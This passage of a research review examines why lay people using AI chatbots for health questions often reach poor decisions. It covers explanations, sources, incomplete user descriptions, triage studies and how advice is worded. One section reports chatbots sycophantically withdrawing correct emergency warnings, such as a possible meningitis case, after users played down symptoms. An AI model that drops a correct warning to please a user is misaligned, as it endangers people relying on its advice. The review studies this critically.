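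Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike, as in the mole experiment. But here they raised accuracy by 11.0 points when the AI was right and lowered it by only 4.6 points when it was wrong, so accuracy improved slightly overall even though the AI was right only half the time. The 58% break-even point from the mole experiment therefore isn't a general rule. The loss was probably smaller partly because most people already agreed with Theta's wrong answers, which left less room for explanations to persuade them.

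Sources on their own raised people's agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered their agreement with wrong ones by 10.0 points. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that drop, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and people clicked on only about a quarter of the occasions when links were available. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time and those who didn't were right 24.2% of the time. Some of this difference may be because careful people click more. It is more surprising that people who clicked still usually gave the wrong answer in these cases, since the sources were genuine and mostly accurate.

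Links can also reassure people who don't read them. Several participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible just because it had sources, and sources increased people's confidence even when the answer was wrong. This would be a bigger problem outside the experiment, where chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims or don't exist. Kim and colleagues tested good sources, so their results are little evidence of how bad ones would affect people.

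Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One was for the answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at roughly half. Participants still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. A visible contradiction probably helped some people reject the answer, although only three questions had one and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

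### Evidence on the same page

If people rarely follow links, a designer can put the evidence next to the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. Each participant saw eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system based on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, judged each claim true or false and was wrong on half of them. Participants could click to see two evidence documents on the same page. They decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

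All three groups saw the AI's verdict and a certainty figure. One group also saw an explanation that supported the verdict with quotations from the evidence. Another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted. The third group saw no explanation.

| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
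| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

People who saw reasons for the AI's verdict used both right and wrong verdicts slightly more, and people who saw reasons for its uncertainty used both slightly less. These differences were small enough to be chance. If they are real, the uncertainty explanations made people somewhat more cautious in general but hardly any better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

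About 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants named the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else, including the explanations. One participant who saw explanations wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the AI's output successfully. Their experiment can't establish this, because it had no comparison group without the evidence. Participants may also have used few of the wrong verdicts partly because they could choose to do more research without penalty. People in Kim and colleagues' experiment had to give an answer, and a parent at two in the morning can't always put off the decision either.

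People also seem to have read the explanations in place of some of the evidence. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Skipping documents saved effort and apparently did little harm here, but it could be risky if an explanation quoted the evidence selectively. The documents didn't name their sources, and some participants judged them by appearance and tended to find those with statistics more credible.

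### What it costs to check a reason

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer an account that could reconcile these findings. They argue that people decide, more or less deliberately, whether checking an explanation is worth the effort. An explanation reduces overreliance only if checking it takes less effort than doing the task oneself. Otherwise, someone willing to make the effort might as well do the task, and everyone else will accept the answer without checking it.

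In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Mazes suited the test because finding the way out can take a long time, while checking whether a proposed route crosses a wall takes seconds. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Explanations that were harder to check worked less well. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

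A simple formula captures the choice. Checking is worthwhile when

cost of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × harm from following it

Suppose a wrong answer would cost someone £200, the AI is wrong one time in ten, and a check would reveal half of its mistakes. The check is then worth up to £10 of the person's time and effort. If the person knows too little about the subject to catch more than one mistake in a hundred, the check is worth at most 20p. This lack of knowledge is often the main obstacle for lay users, and raising the stakes doesn't remove it.

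The account fits the mole experiment fairly well. GPT-4V's reasons took seconds to read, but checking them was no easier than diagnosing the mole, because a person who could tell whether an irregular border indicated cancer could probably have made the diagnosis without help. The similar photographs all carried the diagnosis that the AI had chosen, so people could not compare the mole with examples of the alternative.

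The answer about Brazil's population is much easier to check. Few people know the figures, but anyone who reads the explanation can see that 213 million is about half of 430 million, and fewer people accepted the answer when there was such a contradiction to find. Ease of checking may also explain why people used evidence on the same page more than external links. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people didn't click on a link, and those who did took about a minute longer over the question. When Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the page, most people read it, although the fact-checking task may also have encouraged them.

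But written reasons appear to have made people follow wrong verdicts more often than bare verdicts did, and effort alone doesn't explain that. If participants had skipped the reasons, the two groups should have lost about the same amount of accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that the text changed what people saw. Someone who has just read about an irregular border may see an ambiguous one as irregular. If so, a reason that people can't test still influences them, so it may be worse than no reason.

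Both accounts apply to the parent with the feverish child. A chatbot might justify its advice to stay at home by saying that the child is drinking normally and is easy to wake, which the parent can check in a minute. Or it might say that the symptoms are typical of a viral infection. That may be true and even more medically relevant, but the parent can't easily check it.

### Right advice with wrong reasons

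Experiments on reliance usually count a decision as a success if the person follows correct advice, which leaves out what the person learned from the explanation. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues studied 160 people who worked with an AI whose correct advice sometimes came with an incorrect explanation. People picked up flawed reasoning from these explanations and later did worse when they did the task without the AI.

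Such mistakes are hard to notice because the advice itself works. In Xu and colleagues' experiment too, lay participants readily followed correct verdicts that came with poor written reasons, and they could not have learned from the outcome that the reasons were poor.

At home, the damage might appear only much later. Suppose the chatbot correctly tells the parent that the two-year-old can stay at home, but gives the false reason that a fever below 39°C is harmless at any age. The boy recovers, and the parent remembers the rule. A year later, the family has a six-week-old baby with a temperature of 38.5°C. A fever at that age needs urgent medical attention, but the parent, relying on that rule, may not ask anyone for advice.

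## Why do people with a capable chatbot still reach poor decisions?

In most experiments on reliance, the researchers choose the question, and the AI already has all the information needed to answer it. A parent with a feverish child has to describe the problem without knowing which details matter. A chatbot with extensive medical knowledge can therefore give poor advice, or give good advice that the parent doesn't use.

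### Ten medical scenarios and three chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much of a chatbot's medical knowledge reaches its users. They gave 1,298 British adults up to two of ten written scenarios each and asked them to respond as if they were at home. In one scenario, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

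Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group completed 600 scenarios between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the three models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full text | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full text |
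|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

People without a chatbot chose the level of care about as well as chatbot users did, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If 33% of chatbot users named one, that ratio implies that about 46% of people without a chatbot did.

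The models were much better at naming conditions than at judging urgency. Someone who copied a chatbot's choice of care would have been wrong more than 40% of the time, even if the chatbot had been given every detail of the scenario. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

### Where the information was lost

A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, averaged over the three models, compared with 94.9% when the models had the full text. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. The losses multiply roughly as follows:

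0.949 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

The 0.72 is the share of the models' success that remained when participants described the problem themselves. The 0.50 is an upper limit on the share of correct suggestions that participants adopted. The true share may be lower, because some participants probably named a relevant condition that the chatbot never mentioned.

If participants had described everything perfectly but still ignored half of the correct suggestions, about 47% of their answers would have included a relevant condition. If they had described the problem as badly as they did but used every correct suggestion, about 69% would have. So participants seem to have missed relevant conditions more often because they ignored correct suggestions than because they described the problem badly.

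Participants weren't necessarily careless with good advice, because only 34.0% of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were relevant. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than they would have by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Bean and colleagues didn't penalise wrong conditions, so a participant could have scored about 69% by copying down everything the chatbot mentioned, but outside an experiment, a list on which about two-thirds of the conditions are irrelevant isn't much help.

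This may also explain why these people seem less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than those in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, who followed most of the wrong answers they consulted. The puzzle chatbot gave one answer to accept or reject, whereas the medical chatbots often gave several possibilities, so even someone inclined to trust the chatbot had to choose among them.

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

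Some participants also narrowed the conversation by asking questions such as whether stress could be the cause. Two justified their decisions by treating the chatbot like a person, and one wrote that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have withheld information from the chatbot to test whether its suggestions were right.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot's first answer was correct, but it added wrong suggestions after the participant gave more details. In two others, the chatbot focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another case, a chatbot gave someone in Britain an incomplete American telephone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. But some participants noticed that the chatbot had misunderstood them and guided it back to a correct answer.

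### Details whose importance only an expert can see

Two participants described to GPT-4o a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent treatment of very similar messages, but only the participant who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of such a bleed. GPT-4o's advice to the other participant was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention anyway. But the missing detail probably mattered, and a person who has never heard of this kind of bleed has no reason to mention how quickly the headache came on.

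A detail matters when it makes some medical conditions more or less likely. To choose the right details, a person would already need to know about those conditions, and would then have less need of the chatbot. Telling lay users to "give plenty of detail" helps only partly, because they may describe what they ate at length and leave out the medicine they take.

Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. The parent from the fever example may not mention the child's immune-suppressing medicine unprompted, but almost certainly would if the chatbot asked what medicines the child takes.

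*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests why chatbots may ask too few questions. Language models learn to continue a text, which does not teach them to detect what is missing from it. Further training then rewards answers that people find helpful. This explanation is incomplete, because current chatbots often do ask questions, though not always the ones that matter.

### Questions before advice

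Hua and colleagues call the distance between a vague complaint and a usable description of the problem the "preformulation gap". In their example, someone told ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, that they were throwing up and that it might be food poisoning. ChatGPT listed possible causes, advice about fluids and bland food, and danger signs, then ended with four questions. One asked about major medical conditions, but a person who felt ill might well have stopped reading by then.

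For a small experiment in July 2026, they wrote four cases that began with messages of this kind and became more worrying over later turns. They sent the messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with and without an instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice. The instruction also told the models to correct dangerous plans, recommend a level of care and write a summary the patient could read to a doctor.

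The models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 conversations without the instruction, and in none with it. The instruction made the least difference for a patient who wrote only that their chest hurt, because the models already responded to that with warnings and questions. The models were most likely to give advice too early when the complaint sounded harmless.

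The instruction was less successful at getting the models to ask the right questions. The patient with supposed food poisoning had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Hua and colleagues repeated this case with a simulated patient who gave medical details only when asked. Before the patient mentioned the skipped injection in a scripted message, the diabetes had come up in one of the three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. All the models recognised the danger after that message, so they had the relevant medical knowledge but hadn't asked the question they needed to apply it.

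These four cases, each run once per model and condition, can't show how often this happens. Hua and colleagues also note that the models' final recommendations were usually cautious with or without the instruction. But the example shows why a high rate of correct answers can hide the problem. Suppose that 2 of every 100 people who report vomiting have missed an insulin injection. A chatbot that gives all 100 the usual advice about fluids is right 98 times, but the other two people may be in serious danger. A question about regular medicines would take the other 98 a few seconds to answer.

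People may be willing to answer a chatbot's questions about their situation. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 163 people who had health questions of their own. Participants valued being asked for context, even if it delayed the answer by several turns. In a blinded comparison, they rated a chatbot designed to ask for context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. Those ratings don't show whether participants made better decisions, and people who need an answer urgently may be less patient.

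### Warnings that disappear when the user objects

A chatbot can get the necessary facts, give the right warning and then take it back. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, October 2026) tested three health chatbots on WhatsApp. One advises teachers and parents about children's hearing in South Africa, another coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and the third screens people for a breathing programme in India. The researchers ran them on ChatGPT or Claude and on MedGemma, an open model adapted for medicine. Another AI model simulated the users, who mentioned symptoms gradually and often downplayed them.

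In one conversation, a mother told a chatbot that her child, who had an ear infection, now had a bad headache and was sensitive to light. These can be signs of meningitis, and the chatbot initially treated them as an emergency. When the mother suggested that the infection might be wearing off, the chatbot agreed that this was possible and called it "wonderful news". Another chatbot first told a woman who was 18 weeks pregnant to get urgent care, but then said that light bleeding was usually not a problem if it stopped quickly.

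This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of good advice. Mittal and colleagues say that the simulated users added no new medical information when they played down their symptoms, although one, the mother, also said that the light now bothered her child less. A doctor would consider this, but it wouldn't be enough to rule out meningitis.

A chatbot that never changed its answer would also give poor advice. Some of Bean and colleagues' participants reached the right answer because they corrected the chatbot and it accepted the correction. A chatbot has to distinguish a fact that lowers the risk from a wish that the risk were lower, and frightened or tired people may express both in the same sentence.

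In Kenya, the chatbot initially maintained its warning in only 2 of 9 scenarios in which the user played down symptoms. After several rounds of changes, it did so in all 9. In one later conversation, it kept telling the pregnant woman to go to hospital even though she objected that the bleeding was slight and had almost stopped, that she had no pain and that her partner was at work. The South African chatbot improved less. It refused seven times to tell the mother that she could wait until morning, but never recommended anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon.

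Some of the failures came from the software around the model. In one case that a better model would not have fixed, the chatbot warned a woman about her blood pressure after childbirth, but the system closed the conversation when she replied politely.

Mittal and Mundhra work for UserTrace, the company behind the testing tool, so they have an interest in showing that it finds and helps repair serious faults. During most of the Kenyan tests, an error carried information from one simulated user's conversation into the next, which makes the early results less reliable.

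Simulated users may also behave unlike real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with an AI model, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more than the real participants did. They also did well in different scenarios than the real participants. The simulations in *SIM-UT* therefore show that chatbots can withdraw correct warnings, but not how often this happens to real patients.

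### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions that can advise people how urgently to see a doctor. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it with 60 written cases, varying details such as the patient's sex and race to produce 960 responses. Each time, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency.

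ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. It also overrated the urgency of 64.8% of the cases that patients could safely have monitored at home. But the 64 emergency responses came from only four cases, all involving either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. One explanation included an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but gave it less weight partly because he could still speak in full sentences. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, ChatGPT Health made no such mistakes in 128 responses.

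Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that, in borderline cases only, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation more often when friends or family had played down the symptoms. The share of changed recommendations rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, and nearly all the new ones were still medically acceptable. The effect was much milder than the reversals in *SIM-UT*, but the reassurance was part of a single message and nobody argued with the chatbot afterwards.

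OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse Today, a British news site for doctors. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined a similar objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The original test had required the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. The researchers gave the same 60 cases to six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats.

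| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies underrated, four cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original test's rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The format clearly matters, but free conversation didn't make the models look safer, contrary to what an earlier version of the reply had suggested. The models appeared to underrate emergencies most often when they answered patient-style messages in free text. But every free-text answer scored as a mistake recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the scorers had to place in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many of these answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department under certain conditions, such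 as if a blood sugar reading was high or the patient couldn't take one.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the measured failure depends on the format. Their experiment supports this, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of ChatGPT Health, which they couldn't test because it wasn't available in their region. Each format also produced new answers, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from the advice and how much came only from the scoring.

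The asthma case remains difficult in every format. When the models had only the patient's symptoms, they usually rated it below an emergency, as ChatGPT Health did in 15 of 16 responses. The three doctors who set the original standard used published guidelines and judged it an emergency, but the doctor who reviewed answers for the reply did not think it had to count as one. Part of the 51.6% therefore depends on a medical disagreement that changing the format cannot settle.

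The conditional answers may matter more to a lay user than the scores. A doctor who read 23 of the free-text answers rated 20 of them safe. But advice to go to hospital if a reading is high works only if the person takes the reading, understands it and then goes. The parent who didn't know what laboured breathing looks like had received this kind of advice. Clearer wording can make such advice easier to follow, but no one in these tests had to follow it.

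Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would give less complete information, so the true results would probably be worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues answer that a chatbot can ask for what is missing. The transcripts that Bean and colleagues read partly support both arguments. In 16 conversations, participants began with incomplete information, and they added more in 7 of them. Those chatbots were older, and newer ones may ask for more.

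One of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings is not part of the dispute about format. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis line message in all 16 responses when a person with suicidal thoughts described only their symptoms, but in none when the same description included normal blood test results. The test results were irrelevant to the danger, and no user could have guessed that including them would remove the message.

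### Newer models and the same conversations

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now old models. Newer ones often do better when researchers test them on their own, but their results still vary a good deal. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test with questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

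Models can also avoid missing emergencies by recommending too much care. In one part of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 recognised all 28 emergencies, but only 42% to 46% of all their ratings were correct. GPT-5.4 is much newer than GPT-4o but was hardly more accurate.

Neither test involved lay users, so neither measured what people leave out of their prompts or fail to use from the replies. Bean and colleagues found that this can matter more than the model's knowledge. In some of their scenarios, a model got more than 80% of related medical exam questions right while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer.

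Their figures also allow an estimate of what a better model would have achieved if nothing else had changed. Suppose that a model named a relevant condition every time it had the full text, instead of 94.9% of the time. With the same losses in conversation, the share of users who named one would rise from at most 34.5% to at most

0.345 / 0.949 ≈ 36%

A newer model might do much better than this by asking about the right symptoms or making its most important suggestion harder to overlook. Researchers can find out only by testing it with people who don't already know what to tell it.

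## How should a suggestion be worded so that a lay person can act on it?

A correct suggestion helps only if the reader can find it in the answer and knows what to do with it. In a study by Bean and colleagues, many participants missed the right medical condition even though their chatbot had mentioned it.

To act on a suggestion, a lay user needs to know what to do, how soon, the main reason, what would change the advice and where to check it. For example, an AI might tell the parent of the feverish child that the child can stay at home for the night because he is drinking and wakes easily, to call for help if his breathing changes, and which number to call.

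A chatbot's suggestion to a parent should include the timing, the reason, a clear condition for changing the plan, and a telephone number. Without the timing, the parent may do the right thing too late. The reason lets the parent notice if it doesn't fit their child. The condition lets the parent reconsider the decision during the night, and the parent can still call the number if the chatbot was wrong. This list combines health-communication guidance with what caregivers say is missing from AI answers. It did not come from an experiment.

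### Answers that give several instructions at once

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) describes a user who told ChatGPT-5.5 only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. ChatGPT first advised the user to sit or lie down and sip water, and then to call 911 if the dizziness was "new/severe" or came with any of a dozen other signs. It then listed possible causes and ended with several questions.

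One AI answer about dizziness used the phrase "new/severe", which wouldn't tell someone who had never been dizzy before whether to sip water or call an ambulance. Hua, Na and Ayubcha argue that the best next step was to ask the user questions, with a brief precaution, but the answer left its questions until the end, as did ChatGPT's answer about vomiting. They call this problem "mixed action signals".

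The CARE-Bench benchmark contains 500 cases rebuilt from medical conversations and patients' messages. In most cases, the patient reveals more information over two or three messages. After each message, one of four actions is correct: asking for missing information, advising self-care or monitoring, recommending non-urgent professional care, or recommending urgent care. Eleven models answered 269 test messages twice, once with only the patient's words and once with a short instruction to be brief and safe and to give the appropriate next action.

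GPT-5.5 then classified what each answer told the patient to do. If an answer contained several instructions, GPT-5.5 recorded the strongest one that applied immediately and ignored advice that depended on symptoms the patient hadn't reported. It flagged conflicting instructions, but the flag didn't affect the score, so a confusing answer could count as correct. The results don't show how often answers contained conflicting instructions or whether patients misunderstood them.

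To check the scoring, two people independently classified 120 of the answers. They disagreed on 12, which is some indirect evidence of confusion. The sample deliberately included difficult answers, but the reviewers had written rules and practice examples, which a patient at home does not have.

| Model | Correct action, without and with the instruction | Urgent cases missed | Professional care recommended unnecessarily or too early |
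|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.6%, 56.1% | 15.7%, 9.8% | 43.1%, 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.8%, 62.1% | 19.6%, 13.7% | 34.1%, 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.0%, 63.9% | 15.7%, 23.5% | 61.8%, 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 36.4%, 46.1% | 45.1%, 37.3% | 6.5%, 14.6% |

Instructing the models to be brief and give the next action made all four more accurate overall, but it also changed which mistakes they made. GPT-5.5 missed fewer urgent cases but sent more people to a doctor too early, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite. The instruction alone is evidently not enough to ensure that the suggested action is correct.

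The models did worst when the correct action was to ask for more information. Only 19.0% of answers counted as doing so without the instruction, and 33.5% with it. These figures probably understate how often answers included a question, because an answer that included one and also recommended a doctor counted as a recommendation. The models also did worse on messages from parents than on those from patients themselves (47.0% correct against 59.3%, with the instruction), but only 23 messages came from parents.

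Hua and colleagues limited each answer to roughly 225 words, about a minute of reading. They estimate that this limit may have cut off the correct recommendation in up to 14.3% of answers without the instruction and 4.0% with it. These possible cutoffs make the scores less reliable, but they also suggest that some models put the most important advice so late that a hurried reader might miss it.

Health websites have long had to cover several levels of urgency on one page. The British health service's design guide, NHS's *Care cards*, provides a separate box for each of three levels of care. Ireland's version, HSE's *Care cards*, labels them non-urgent, urgent and emergency. The NHS guide advises ordering the boxes by how likely and how serious the symptoms are, so a page on headaches starts with non-urgent care and a page on head injuries starts with emergencies. Unlike a web page, a chatbot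 can ask the reader questions first and then show only the advice that applies, so it doesn't need several boxes.

### What caregivers liked and what they missed

Caregivers' preferences broadly agree with this. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) showed 191 American caregivers GPT-4o's answers to questions about children's infections. GPT-4o had answered each of 40 questions in four styles (brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic). Each caregiver rated six answers on eight qualities and on overall satisfaction, which produced 1,146 sets of ratings.

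Before they saw any answers, the caregivers considered accuracy and credibility most important. But usefulness, which included guidance on next steps and urgency, turned out to have the strongest link with satisfaction. Each extra point for usefulness on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of a higher satisfaction rating by 2.53, if the other ratings stayed the same. If those odds were even to begin with, the probability would rise from 50% to

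2.53 / (1 + 2.53) ≈ 72%

The odds ratio for comprehensiveness (the range of topics an answer covered) was only 1.05, which could easily be due to chance. The odds ratio for thoroughness (the depth of detail) was 2.15, so caregivers did not simply prefer less information. The two qualities are similar enough that the thoroughness rating may have captured some of the effect of comprehensiveness.

The caregivers' comments help explain this. Of 415 critical comments, 120 were about answers that were too long or didn't get to the point, and 116 were about answers that lacked detail. Huang and colleagues read the comments about missing detail more closely and found that people often wanted something specific, such as what to do next, when to seek help, why the advice made sense or where it came from. Some caregivers said they would rather get a short answer first and ask for more if they needed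 it.

Huang and colleagues didn't test whether caregivers understood the answers or would have acted correctly on them, and satisfaction doesn't show either. The accuracy rating recorded only how correct an answer seemed, so a short, confident and wrong answer might have scored well. About 72% of the caregivers had at least a bachelor's degree, and people who find reading harder may have different needs.

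### Disclaimers

Some caregivers welcomed reminders to consult a doctor when an answer dealt with doses or potentially serious symptoms. Others found the same reminders repetitive or patronising when the question was minor, and one said they reduced confidence in the advice. Huang and colleagues conclude that such disclaimers raise trust in higher-risk cases and lower confidence in lower-risk ones.

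The evidence for this is thin. It comes from 23 comments that praised disclaimers and 18 that criticised them, and the researchers didn't compare the same answer with and without a disclaimer. Lower confidence could also be good if the advice is wrong.

A disclaimer that appears on every answer can't help anyone tell a risky answer from a safe one. A specific limit is more useful. A parent already knows that the AI is not a doctor, but if it says "I can't see how he is breathing," they know what to check.

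### Reading grades and whether a reader can act

Many organisations check their texts with a readability formula, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs. The widely used Flesch-Kincaid formula is

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

A readability formula such as Flesch-Kincaid can detect long words and sentences, but it can't show whether advice is clear, correct or possible to follow. "Do not wait until morning" and "You can wait until morning" both get a grade of about 2.9 because each has five words and seven syllables. A parent who followed the wrong one could put a child in danger.

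The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) is a more detailed method. According to *What Is the PEMAT?*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), professionals use it to give a text separate scores for understandability and actionability. A text is understandable if people with different backgrounds and levels of health literacy can explain its key messages, and actionable if they can identify what to do. For printed texts, 17 items assess understandability and 7 assess actionability, and each score is the percentage of applicable items that the text meets.

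Chatbot answers often score much higher for understandability than for actionability. In *Large language models and child mortality*, answers about the causes of death in children under five had a median of 77% for understandability and 0% for actionability. In *Challenges of using generative AI for patient education in chronic heart failure*, the medians were 69% and 20%, although answers about daily management and prevention reached 40% for actionability.

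The gap between understandability and actionability depends partly on the question, because someone who asks what causes heart failure may not want instructions. But it also appears in *Comparative evaluation of large language models for esophageal cancer patient education*, where answers scored 80% for understandability and 60% for actionability, against a recommended minimum of 70%. The gap isn't inevitable, since ChatGPT and DeepSeek both had a median actionability score of 80% in *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, which dealt with bruised lungs.

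PEMAT scores also have limits. AHRQ warns that an understandable text can be inaccurate and recommends testing materials with patients. *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education* treats the scores as experts' ratings of clarity and practical usability, not as evidence of how well a chatbot counsels people. "Keep him at home and give him plenty to drink" is actionable, but it is the wrong advice for a child who needs hospital care.

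### Simpler text and what can go missing

AI systems can also put difficult text into plainer words. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 people read either original or AI-simplified texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, then answered multiple-choice questions. Those who read the simplified texts scored 3.9 percentage points higher and found the task slightly easier. *Comparative Evaluation of Text and Audio Simplification* (2025) found that simplifying health information improved comprehension whether people read it or heard it, but people with stronger English still did better.

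An average score can hide the loss of a detail that matters to only a few readers. For example, the NHS's *Fever in children* tells parents to call 111, the NHS advice line, if a baby under three months has a temperature of 38°C or higher, or 39°C or higher for a baby of three to six months. "Call if the temperature reaches 39°C" is shorter, easier to remember and just as useful to most readers, but it could mislead parents of babies under three months.

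A plain version can also repeat a fault in the original. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) deals with "spin", wording that makes a medical trial's results look better than they are. It warns that spin could mislead lay readers if it influences the plain-language versions that AI models write.

Psychologists distinguish the gist of information, its essential meaning, from verbatim detail such as exact numbers. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) compared AI summaries of both kinds in two experiments with 54 people each. Participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time, took notes and could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o mini to summarise them. With the assistant, they chose more accurately and felt more confident, especially when it was hard to predict whether further searching would be worthwhile. Gist summaries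 seemed to help people combine the information efficiently, while verbatim summaries led them to search more.

These experiments were small and involved choices with little urgency, but they suggest that someone comparing care homes over several weeks may benefit from detail that would only slow down the parent of a sick child. Mid and South Essex ICS, a regional NHS body, gives that parent a good gist by advising that how a child seems compared with usual matters more than the child's temperature. Some details, such as telephone numbers, medicine doses and age limits, must stay exact even in a short answer.

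### Asking the person to explain the advice back

Patients can misunderstand even a clear answer, so health workers use a check called teach-back, in which the patient explains the advice in their own words. The *Teach back Checklist* (2020), from the Australian health organisation Healthy North Coast, recommends that the worker first make it clear that explaining well is the worker's responsibility, then ask open questions that don't embarrass the person. If the person gets something wrong, the worker explains it again and asks them to restate the whole message. AHRQ's *Primary care health literacy assessment* describes teach-back as a way for staff to find out whether they have been clear enough.

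A chatbot could do something similar, but it would need to ask a question that the parent can't answer just by copying its words. A parent asked what would make them call for help could copy "laboured breathing" from the chatbot's answer without knowing what it looks like. Asking what they would see if the child were struggling to breathe would probably reveal that they didn't know. The chatbot could then describe the signs, such as the skin pulling in around the ribs.

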